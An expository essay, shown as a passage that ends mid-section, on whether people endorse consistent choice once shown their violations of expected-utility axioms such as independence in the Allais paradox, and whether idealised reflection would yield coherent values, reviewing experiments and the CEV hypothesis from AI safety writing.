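# Whether people endorse consistent choice when shown their inconsistencies, and whether reflection yields coherent values

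## The argument and the terms it needs

People often make choices that contradict one another. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides exact tests for such contradictions, and economists and psychologists have used them on people since the 1950s, mostly by offering lotteries. When shown the conflict, many of those who fail say they would rather follow a consistent rule, though some of them then go on choosing as before. Some writers take this stated preference for consistency as a sign that a person with more intelligence, time and feedback would arrive at a coherent set of values. That conclusion covers everything a person cares about, while the evidence comes mostly from choices between lotteries, so examining the steps between them requires some exact terms.

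### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. It consists of two separate choices, with prizes in dollars. In one of them a person picks between:

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

In the other, the same person picks between:

- C: an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
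- D: a 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Each preference has a plausible reason. When a million is certain, even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems foolish. When both options will probably yield nothing, it seems worth giving up one percentage point of chance for a prize five times as large.

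The two answers do not fit together under expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose between lotteries. On that account every outcome has a number, its utility, and the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A rational person takes the lottery with the higher average. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Then:

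- Preferring A to B means u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
- Preferring D to C means 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The same two quantities appear in both lines, in opposite order. No choice of numbers satisfies both.

Expected utility theory allows for caution. Lottery B pays 1.39 million on average, but a utility function can describe somebody who turns it down for a certain million. If the scale is set so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, both choices depend only on whether u(5) is above or below 1.1. Someone for whom it is below takes A and C, the safer option each time, while someone for whom it is above takes B and D. A person who wants to repair the Allais answers can therefore adopt either pair, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

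A raffle with 100 numbered tickets makes the conflict easier to see:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. With that last column covered, A is identical to C, and B to D. A person who chooses A over B but D over C has let that column change their preference, even though within each choice it pays the same whichever option they take.

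### The axioms

In this field, an axiom is a general rule that preferences ought to satisfy. Experimenters have tested quite a few axioms on people, and five matter most here.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X |
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them | Having no settled view of X against Y |
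| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers | The Allais answers |
| Sure-thing principle | Outcomes that are the same whichever option the person takes do not affect the choice | The Allais answers, set out as tickets |
| Stochastic dominance | If one lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some level, the person prefers it | Taking a 9% chance of 5 million over a 10% chance of it |

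To see how independence works, let Q be a lottery that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Lottery A, a certain million, can be described as an 11% chance of a million mixed with an 89% chance of a million. B is an 11% chance of Q mixed with the same 89% chance of a million. C and D replace that 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, the shared 89% doesn't matter, so both choices depend only on whether the person prefers a million to Q. The sure-thing principle is the version for uncertain events, such as which ticket comes up. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who made it an axiom in 1954, had given the Allais answers himself before he changed his mind.

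The Allais answers do not violate stochastic dominance. A gives a better chance of winning at least 1 million, and B gives a better chance of winning 5 million, so neither is better at every prize level. The same is true of C and D.

Completeness differs from the other requirements because a person can violate it without contradicting themselves. Someone who cannot say whether they would rather be a good teacher or a good carpenter lacks a preference between the two, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person would take whichever career came with an extra ten dollars, but few people facing a hard choice of career feel that ten dollars would settle it. Pointing out contradictions to such a person gives them no basis for forming the missing preference.

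### What the utility theorem proves, and what it leaves open

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an axiomatic basis for expected utility. Their theorem uses four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity, which is more technical, requires that if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If a person's preferences over all lotteries satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure from different zero points and in different units. Conversely, anybody who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

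A person's preferences are coherent when one utility function represents all of them. "Consistent" is a weaker term, meaning only that a few choices, or a rule and a choice, do not conflict with one another. Someone can be consistent about every pair of lotteries shown in an experiment and still have preferences that are far from coherent.

The theorem applies only if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms. It does not show that anyone's preferences do, or that they should. It also does not limit what a person can value. *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), a defence of the axioms posted on the forum LessWrong by a contributor writing as Benja, makes this point with an imaginary Alice. She "can care about anything she damn well likes", and she decides how much of one good she would risk for another. Theorists disagree about what the utility numbers are. Some, including Allais,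 think they measure something real, such as strength of desire. Others think they are only a convenient way of writing down preferences.

A more awkward gap is that the argument doesn't settle what counts as an outcome. A defender of the Allais answers can reply that going home with nothing is worse under B than under D, because under B the person has knowingly given up a certain million. If that outcome is called "nothing, with regret" and given its own utility, the algebra above no longer yields a contradiction. Benja makes the same move with a parent who has one old car and two children. The parent does not mind which child gets the car, yet would rather toss a coin than choose. This preference seems to violate independence, since the coin toss is only a mixture of two options the parent likes equally. Benja's answer is that "I tossed a coin and the younger one got it" is a different outcome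 from "I picked the younger one". This seems right about the parent, but there is no obvious limit to such redescription. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function, and coherence becomes trivial. Calling somebody's values coherent is therefore meaningful only if the descriptions of the outcomes are fixed beforehand.

Whether people should obey the axioms at all is a separate question. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, an overview, calls theorems of this kind the most compelling argument for expected utility, because they derive it from modest and intuitively plausible constraints. Benja argues similarly for independence, saying that if learning one fact would make an option look better to you, and learning the opposite would make it look no worse, you should already think better of it.

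Allais disagreed, and he meant his example as a reason. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, studied the 1952 Paris conference where economists argued over these matters and found that Allais had presented the paradox as a normative argument, about "the rational man" as opposed to the "real man". Textbooks often present it instead as a discovery about how people behave. If Allais was right, a person who gives the two answers and stands by them after thinking it over has made no mistake.

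A person can also give the two answers by following a fixed rule. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², unlikely gains count for less than their probability. If the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the person chooses A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so the person chooses D. Somebody who applies this formula to every choice has a policy they can state, defend and stick to. But their choices violate independence, so they are not coherent in the sense of the utility theorem. When a person in an experiment asks for "a consistent rule",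 one therefore has to check which rule they mean.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument from people's reactions to the coherence of their values goes as follows.

1. A person's choices conflict with one another. (Empirical, once an axiom has settled what counts as a conflict.)
2. Shown the conflict, the person endorses a consistent policy, whether or not they then follow it. (Empirical.)
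3. More intelligence, more time and more feedback would extend this to all of the person's choices. (Empirical in kind, but about conditions that nobody can create.)
4. So idealised reflection yields a coherent value system. (The conclusion, which needs a normative premise as well.)

Idealised reflection here means an imagined process of thinking with far more ability, time and information than people have.

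Experiments can test Premise 2 more directly than the other premises. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, showed them which choices broke the axioms, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted almost all of the axioms better. The comments under Benja's post are a less formal version of this exercise. One reader reports having circular preferences. Another asks for an example of a circle that anyone endorses, "rather than regarding as bugs that should be resolved somehow", and a third says they try to fix a circle when they notice one. A fourth, who thinks of the mind as a crowd of small agents, is not sure about culling an "internal Congress" for the sake of a coherent utility function. Readers of a forum devoted to rationality are not a representative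 sample, and even they did not all endorse consistency.

The clause "whether or not they then follow it" makes premise 2 easier to satisfy but weakens its support for the conclusion. Someone might approve of the sure-thing principle, see that A and D violate it, and still keep A and D. Their approval and their choice are then conflicting evidence about what they value. The conclusion requires treating the approval as the better guide and the choice as a lapse. That is the normative premise missing from the list, and counting how many people approve of something cannot establish it. One could just as well conclude that the person agreed to an abstract sentence without much thought and that the choice shows what they value. Philosophers have also raised the broader doubt of whether an idealised self's verdicts have any authority over the actual self.

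Premise 3 requires more than its wording suggests. It generalizes from a few conflicts chosen by an experimenter to all conflicts. It also assumes that the repairs fit together, although resolving a conflict between two choices may create a conflict with a third. It requires that a utility function can represent the policies people endorse, which is not true of Buchak's formula. For full coherence, reflection must also form preferences where people have none, since completeness allows no gaps. That is a different task from removing contradictions. The word "feedback" covers one more argument, that people with inconsistent preferences will lose by them. The most vivid example is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person but together leave them worse off.

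### Where the conclusion comes from

The conclusion appears in nearly this form in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* (2019), a forum post about AI safety. The post lists four claims, because people were arguing for and against utility functions without saying which claim they meant. Two concern the behaviour of future AI systems. The third, the "human utility hypothesis", is that utility functions are often a useful model of people's current preferences. The fourth, the "CEV hypothesis", is that for any person there is some utility function to which their values would converge, given the appropriate time and resources for reflection. Someone can accept the CEV hypothesis while rejecting the human utility hypothesis, and the Allais answers are a good reason to think the human utility hypothesis is at least inexact.

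The post's author suggested that the main argument for applying utility functions to people was that most of economics rests on them. A commenter offered a better argument. People are not well modelled as perfect maximisers, the commenter wrote, but "utility theory is a theory of what we can reflectively/coherently value." If a system aims at the values people would endorse on reflection, one might expect those values to be coherent because of the familiar arguments for expected utility, including the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and the money pumps. The commenter allowed that a reader might find these arguments lacking, and later admitted to not being fully convinced by them. Others were more doubtful. One thought it reasonable to hold that the CEV hypothesis is false because "humans are just hopeless", even if very capable machines turn out coherent. Another found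 the notion largely ill-defined, since it is unclear how much a person can change through reflection and still be the same person.

The initials come from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at. Yudkowsky proposed whatever humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had come closer to being the people we would like to be. He did not assume that people start out coherent: "Any given human is inconsistent under reflection", and human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

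### Three different conclusions

The name has also caused some confusion, because "coherent" in the 2004 essay mostly means something else. Yudkowsky used it for strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people. For self-contradiction within one person he had a separate term, "muddle", and for cases where the result of extrapolating somebody's wishes is unpredictable he had "spread". These are three different ways for reflection to go wrong, and they correspond roughly to three claims that discussions of the subject tend to run together:

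- Reflection ends in some coherent system. For each person, every good way of reflecting leads to preferences that a utility function can represent, though perhaps a different function for each way of reflecting.
- Reflection ends in only one system for each person. Whatever order the arguments come in and whoever presents them, the same person ends up with the same utility function.
- Reflection ends in the same system for everybody.

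The Allais answers show how the claim that reflection ends somewhere coherent differs from the claim that it has only one possible endpoint. Suppose a woman gives those answers, sees the conflict and wants to remove it. She may decide that she was too timid about the certain million and switch from A to B, or that she was too bold with the long shots and switch from D to C. Either change would make her choices consistent. If every good way of reflecting led her to one change or the other, that would fit the first claim. The second claim also requires that she make the same change whether she starts by thinking about the certain million or about the long shots. An experiment that records only whether people become more consistent cannot distinguish these two situations. It would also have to record which choice they changed, and whether a different presentation would have led them to change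 the other one.

The CEV hypothesis of 2019 posits a single utility function for each person, so it already includes the uniqueness claim, at least for whatever conditions of reflection count as "appropriate". Its author set aside the idea that everyone would converge on roughly the same values as an extra assumption with little bearing on whether utility functions are relevant. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions of a person's volition might settle into different self-consistent endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he was willing to accept this provided the result was a good place to live.

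Experiments that confront people with their own choices provide evidence on the first two claims. They provide very little evidence about agreement between people. Someone who always takes A and C and someone who always takes B and D are both consistent in these choices, so neither can point to a contradiction in the other's choices.

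## Telling a real inconsistency from noise, indifference or a misdescribed choice

Showing people that their choices conflict is informative only if the choices really do conflict. People can appear to violate an axiom because they ticked the wrong box, had no preference between the options, mixed their answers on purpose, or saw a difference between two options that the experimenter treated as one. In none of these cases would a changed answer show whether they approve of the axiom. Someone who ticked the wrong box, for example, will correct the answer when an experimenter points it out, whatever they think of the sure-thing principle.

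### Random error

Suppose a person truly prefers A to B and C to D in the Allais choices, and so satisfies expected utility theory. On each question, they have probability e of picking the lottery they like less, through inattention or misreading, and errors on the two questions are independent. With e = 0.15, their answers are distributed as follows.

| Answers | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
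| A and C | No slip | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% |
| A and D | Slip on the second question | 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% |
| B and C | Slip on the first question | 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75% |
| B and D | Slips on both | 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% |

This person seems inconsistent when they slip exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e), or 25.5%. In a group made up entirely of such people, about a quarter would fail the test.

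Errors of this kind can also look like learning. If an experimenter asks the people who failed the same two questions again, 74.5% of them will pass the second time, because their errors were random. If the experimenter had explained the axiom in between, the explanation would seem to have caused the improvement.

The direction of the violations helps to show whether they are more than error. In the table, the pair A and D is exactly as common as the pair B and C. The same is true for a person who truly prefers B and D, and therefore for any mixture of the two types. If far more people choose A and D than B and C, that points to something other than noise.

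That inference holds only if the error rates on the two questions are equal, and they may not be. Someone who prefers A and C might err only 5% of the time when one option is a guaranteed million, but 25% of the time when choosing between two similar long shots. They would then choose A and D with probability 23.75% and B and C with probability 3.75%, so error alone would make the first pattern more than six times as common as the second. But as long as people err less than half the time on each question, no mixture of consistent people will choose A and D more than half the time. So when a majority of a large group gives the Allais answers, error cannot be the whole explanation.

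Asking the same question twice is a more direct check. Two answers to an identical question cannot violate independence, so how often people change their answer measures how unsteady their answers are. An experimenter can compare that rate with how often their answers to the two different questions conflict.

### What repetition does without any feedback

*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) probably reports the largest experiment of this kind on lotteries. Its 308 participants, at the universities of St Andrews and Bonn, chose five times from each of 15 menus of lotteries. Nine menus offered two lotteries, four offered three and two offered four, with prizes between nothing and 24 pounds or euros. Everyone saw the menus in the same order in the first 15 and last 15 of the 75 decisions, and in a random order in between.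 Participants got no feedback and saw no lottery played out until the end, when the experimenters drew one decision and paid according to it. Participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now", but if that decision was drawn, they had to choose after all and lost 0.50 from the prize.

One pair of menus tested independence. The first offered a choice between:

- X: a 25% chance of nothing, a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20
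- Y: a 25% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24

The second menu offered a choice between a half chance of playing X and a half chance of playing Y, with nothing otherwise. The experimenters displayed these options as ordinary lotteries, with awkward probabilities such as 22.5%. Independence requires anyone who chooses X from the first menu to choose the half chance of X from the second. X and Y are both worth 12 on average, and neither is a certain payoff or a remote chance, so this test differs from the Allais choices.

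Contraction consistency means that a person who picks an option from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that still includes it. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids choosing A when B is available and then choosing B when A is available. Stable attitudes to risk means always choosing the safer lottery, or always the riskier one, in pairs where one is safer by a standard that every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would accept. Decisiveness, the observable counterpart of completeness, means always choosing something.

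| Requirement | Violated it in the first 15 decisions | Violated it in the last 15 | Opportunities per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | 62% | 33% | 20 pairs of menus |
| Weak axiom of revealed preference | 60% | 31.5% | More than 20 |
| Stable attitudes to risk | 36% | 26% | 3 pairs of menus |
| Independence | 32% | 25% | 1 pair of menus |
| Transitivity | 25% | 12% | 5 triples of lotteries |
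| Decisiveness | 16% | 15% | 15 menus |
| Stochastic dominance | 7% | 3% | 2 menus |

The last column matters because a person with 20 chances to slip will fail more often than one with a single chance, so the table does not show that people find independence easier than contraction consistency. The fall in independence violations is uncertain, since its p-value is 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, though it is significant in a regression that controls for participants' ability and background.

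Overall, the share of participants whose 15 choices fitted a single strict ranking rose from 34% to 57.5%, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility theory rose from 24% to 40%. Participants who reached a consistent ranking only by the end scored slightly higher on a reasoning test than those who never reached one (0.63 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Violations of contraction consistency and of transitivity fell by about half with nobody pointing out a conflict or mentioning a rule. If an experimenter shows people their violations, lets them choose again and finds half of the violations gone, the second look alone might account for the drop. A fair test of feedback needs a comparison group that sees the same questions again and hears nothing about the conflict. The effect of repetition alone may also vary between settings. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe three smaller experiments,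 each with just over 50 people, of which only one found clear improvement from repetition without feedback.

It is less clear what participants gained from repetition. When someone had chosen differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and last rounds, the experimenters asked which lottery they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen later. Participants preferred the later choice in 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%. This suggests that they were finding out what they wanted, although the later choice was also fresher in their memory.

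Participants may also have found a shortcut. Their average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. Always choosing the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing would satisfy every requirement in the table on every menu except the two that test independence, where the rule gives a tie. Improvement was also weak on independence. The two economists retitled the paper *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* when they revised it in December 2025. "Convergence" is perhaps the safer word, since it could describe the effect of either a shortcut or learning.

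The independence result also shows why violations should be checked against answers to repeated questions. Between the first and last rounds, 86 of the 308 participants (28%) changed their answer on the menu of X and Y, and 93 (30%) did so on the menu of half chances, though the questions were identical. If slips alone caused the switching, the error rates would be about 17% and 18%, and a group that fully accepted independence would seem to violate it 29% of the time. The observed violation rates were 32% at the start and 25% at the end. Some of those violations were not contradictions, since a person who picks X and then declines to choose between the half chances also counts as violating independence. These results are therefore little evidence that anyone rejects independence, and a participant told of their "violation" might reasonably have been unconcerned.

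### Indifference

People may also switch because they do not mind which option they get. Dohmen and Gerasimou call this the indifference hypothesis and tested it by pooling each person's five answers to each menu. If a participant sometimes chose X and sometimes Y, both counted as acceptable choices. They then checked whether one ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all the pooled choices.

Eighty participants, or 26%, were consistent; 34 of them had a strict ranking and 46 had at least one tie. More than half of the consistent people would therefore have seemed inconsistent to an experimenter who ignored indifference. Fifty-three people also fitted expected utility theory throughout, 21 of them with ties.

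Davidson and Marschak, who ran early experiments on variable choice, warned in 1959 that counting every switch as indifference would make indifference seem to be everywhere. Pooling mostly avoids this problem because the ties have to fit together. Someone who is indifferent between X and Y when offered only those two fails the test by always choosing X when a worse third lottery is added. Roughly three-quarters of the participants failed, so pooling does not excuse every inconsistency. The test is also harsh, since a single slip in five answers counts as a tie that choices from the other menus must match.

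About half of the participants violated transitivity in their pooled choices, but none of them always chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. No one chose a dominated lottery every time, either. The violations came from answers that varied, so they are poor examples of a conflict that a person needs to resolve.

A small bonus can reveal indifference, as with the extra ten dollars in the choice of careers. Duffy and Smith (2024) note in *The random thickness of indifference* that in standard models of variable choice, an exact tie has probability zero and the slightest change in utility breaks it. Someone who keeps switching between two options after one gains ten cents is therefore making errors or has no settled preference.

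The people who declined to choose were not indifferent either, because an indifferent person has no reason to risk a fee to avoid choosing. In each round, about 15% of participants declined at least once, and repetition did not reduce this share. Twenty participants declined all five times to choose between the half chances of X and Y. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished tentative gaps in a person's preferences, which more thought might fill, from assertive ones, where the person holds that the options cannot be ranked. Dohmen and Gerasimou read the steady rate as a sign of assertive gaps, though they allow that people may have declined to choose between the half chances just because the arithmetic was too tedious for the money involved.

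### Mixing answers on purpose

People can also vary their answers deliberately. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) studies a bet where this makes sense. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A participant bets on white, green or yellow and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn from its urn. Betting on white wins with probability 49%. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 50% whatever the second urn contains, because the coin has an even chance of picking whichever colour is drawn.

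When the experimenters included the coin toss among the options, 26% of participants took it and 37% bet on white. Another group first watched two short videos with matching scripts. One explained that the coin secures a 50% chance of winning, and the other stressed that the chance is unknown once the coin has landed. Watching both made people more likely to randomise, with 55% taking the coin and 23% betting on white.

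Someone who faces the bet twice, and is paid for one round chosen at random, can get the same protection without a coin by betting on green once and yellow once. To an experimenter who expects a fixed preference, this looks like a change of mind. Kuzmics and colleagues knew that inconsistent answers can be a hedge, so they allowed each participant only one choice. Their results therefore show that many people will randomise deliberately when offered the means, but not how often people do so across repeated questions.

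Under expected utility theory, this kind of hedge gains nothing when the lotteries' odds are known. A coin toss between X and Y is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. Anyone who strictly prefers the toss is deliberately violating the independence axiom. One way to detect these people is to tell participants that they will get the same question several times in a row, since those who then switch cannot have forgotten their earlier answer.

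### Taking the worse lottery on purpose

Choosing a dominated lottery looks like the plainest of mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested whether it always is, using lotteries like these, with prizes in euros:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery M | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

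Lotteries L and M both pay 30 with probability 20%. L pays 9 with probability 42% and M pays 9 with probability 38%, so L dominates M. But if the last column comes up, a person who chose L gets nothing when M would have paid 30. Someone who dreads that regret has a reason to choose M. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at a third of the stakes, 42% of 90 people chose M.

Herweg and colleagues asked 237 participants in Bonn whether they wanted each of four axioms to determine their choices, had them choose between lotteries, then showed them both sets of answers and let them revise anything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom and also approved of the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not approve of it. Of the 240 violations that met one of these definitions, 167 were intentional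 and 73 were mistakes. For the dominance axiom, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

The 70% figure for intentional violations probably overstates how many people had thought the matter through. To count as making a mistake, a participant had to go back and change a lottery. But participants who had rejected an axiom at the start could count as violating it intentionally without changing anything, and 118 of the 167 cases came from such participants. Only 49 involved someone withdrawing approval they had previously given. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their strategies, but the classification relies on what they did. It identifies violations that people let stand, and it is a guess that they did so out of regret.

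A third group of 112 participants saw each lottery as a plain list of prizes and chances, without the columns that match one lottery's outcomes to the other's. None of them chose a dominated lottery. This fits the regret explanation, since they could not tell which prize they might miss. But the plain list also makes it much easier to see that L is better, so the result fits simple confusion equally well.

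### When two options are the same

If regret is the reason for taking M, the experimenter has misdescribed the choice, as in the defence of the Allais answers that treats "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome. The same thing can happen without a lottery. A dinner guest who thinks it rude to take the last apple takes one from a bowl of two but nothing from a bowl of one. This appears to violate contraction consistency, because the guest preferred an apple to nothing and then, with fewer options, preferred nothing to an apple. The conflict disappears if "the last apple in the bowl" is a different option from "an apple", because the two choices then have no apple in common.

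The redescription is plainly right about the guest, but redescription needs a limit here too. If every description could mention the rest of the menu, no option would ever appear on two menus, so nobody could violate contraction consistency or transitivity.

Restricting which differences between options can explain an apparent inconsistency keeps the axioms meaningful. The person should care about the difference enough to give something up for it. A guest who minds taking the last apple, for example, should prefer a slightly bruised apple from a full bowl to a perfect one that is the last in its bowl. The difference should also carry over to new cases, so the same guest should hesitate over the last pear or slice of cake, and happily take the apple when the host brings in another bowl. Finally, the person should be able to name the difference before anyone points out the conflict, because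 a distinction that appears only afterwards may be just an excuse.

To identify a real inconsistency, an experimenter can ask people whether two options are the same to them before showing them any conflict, and then judge their choices by that answer. If someone says the options are the same, gives the same conflicting answers on several occasions, and turns down a small bonus to switch, they have a real inconsistency to think about.

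## Presenting people with an argument for consistency

In May 1952, Leonard Savage was in Paris for a symposium on the theory of risk, to present the axioms that would form the core of his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Over lunch, Allais asked him to choose between pairs of imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle. Allais later recalled asking about 20 questions and getting an answer that conflicted with the axioms every time. Savage's book discusses only one pair of choices, but it sets out the argument that changed his mind. Experimenters have since tested whether arguments of this kind change other people's minds.

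### Savage's argument

The gambles had the same structure as A, B, C and D, with prizes half as large. Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C. He then imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets and wrote down what each ticket would pay.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
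| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

From there he reasoned roughly as follows.

1. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so it makes no difference which gamble he took.
2. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, both choices come down to the same question: would he rather have $500,000 for certain, or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000?
3. Faced with that question alone, he would take the $500,000.
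4. So he should prefer A to B, and C to D.

Savage kept his preference for A and gave up his preference for D. He wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error", though he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

Savage decided which answer to change in the third step, where he consulted his own taste. The table alone could not settle this, because someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven could follow the same steps and end up with B and D. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct Savage's thinking to answer the philosopher John Broome's doubt about how a person gets from believing that rationality requires something to satisfying that requirement. They argue that Savage managed it because he thought about tickets and prizes rather than starting from a premise about what rationality requires,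 and his preferences came to fit the axiom as a result.

The same paper is less encouraging for economists who want to correct people's choices on their behalf. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. At least one of those choices must change for the person's preferences to be transitive, but an outsider cannot tell which one from the choices alone. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the outsider would have to find where the person's thinking went wrong to call a particular choice the mistake.

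### Replies from Allais and Ellsberg

Allais thought that certainty had a value of its own, which Savage's method of reading the table ignores. The last column pays the same under A as under B, but under A it combines with the other two columns to make the $500,000 certain. Someone who moves from A to B gives up that certainty, whereas neither C nor D offers any certainty to give up. A follower of Savage can answer that certainty is not a prize, because the holders of A and B are equally rich if ticket 50 comes up. A follower of Allais can reply that people have to choose before the draw, when they must consider the whole range of possible results.

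Allais also had an unusual idea of what would settle the dispute. Mongin argues that Allais was concerned less with whether choices are rational than with whether the person making them is. On that view, one could learn about rational choice by watching what sensible people do. Savage was about as well qualified a subject as Allais could have found, so Savage's first answers would be some evidence of what is rational, even though he withdrew them.

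A second challenge came from the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second contains 50 of each. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer the second urn to the first whether they are betting on red or black.

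If these bets revealed probabilities, both red and black would be more likely to come from the second urn than from the first. That is impossible, since the chances of red and black add up to 1 in each urn. Anyone with these preferences violates either the sure-thing principle or the requirement of a complete and transitive ranking.

Ellsberg accepted that Savage's axioms are plausible in most situations, for himself as well as for Savage. But he claimed that in situations like this one "many otherwise reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform" to them, even after reflection. He counted Savage among those who persisted in violating the axioms, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. According to Zappia in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*, this is why the example caused trouble for the theory as a standard of rational choice and not only as a description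 of behaviour. In private correspondence, Savage said he would think carefully about a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could provide one.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, though. He collected a large number of responses under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", many of them from colleagues who knew the theory. He also noted that one could conclude from such responses either that the axioms are unacceptable in these cases or only that they fail to predict what people choose after reflection. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa favoured another conclusion, that people need more drill in following the axioms.

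### The first experiments

Raiffa's suggestion implies that people will accept the axiom if someone explains it properly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a similar claim in 1979, when they introduced prospect theory, a rival to expected utility as a description of behaviour. They wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they realise that their preferences are inconsistent. Dietrich and colleagues observe that Kahneman and Tversky did not describe how people would reason their way to this correction.

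The economist Itzhak Gilboa turned the idea into a test in 2010, defining behaviour as rational for a particular person if they do not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. He recommended that theorists "go out and preach" the classical theory. The theory succeeds as a standard for people who want to change their choices after hearing it explained. If people don't want to change them, their violations count as rational.

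Experimenters had been doing something like this since the 1960s. MacCrimmon (1968) held free-form discussions with his participants about several axioms. In a conversation, the experimenter can find out what a person has misunderstood and explain it again. But the experimenter, an expert sitting in the room, may also pressure the person without meaning to. Moskowitz (1974) studied how the presentation of a problem and feedback on the answers affect choices in Allais's problems and in similar ones by another French economist, Morlat.

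The best-known of these early experiments appeared in Paul Slovic and Tversky's *Who accepts Savage's axiom?*, also published in 1974. The 29 participants answered a version of the Allais problems, read arguments for the answers they had not given, and then chose again. The most common response was still to violate the sure-thing principle. Researchers have often cited this result as evidence that thoughtful people reject the principle.

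It is weak evidence for that conclusion. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by answering carelessly or stubbornly sticking to a first answer. The sample was also very small. If 60% of a population would violate the principle, samples of 29 people will commonly show rates anywhere from 42% to 78%. The effect of an argument that changed one person's mind in ten could easily go unnoticed in a group of that size.

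### Repeating the test with paid choices

Almost fifty years later, Humphrey and Kruse (2023), two economists at the University of Osnabrück, repeated the test with 147 participants and real money. The sessions took place over video calls because of the pandemic. Each person made 32 decisions, and the computer picked one at random to determine their payout. Participants earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part.

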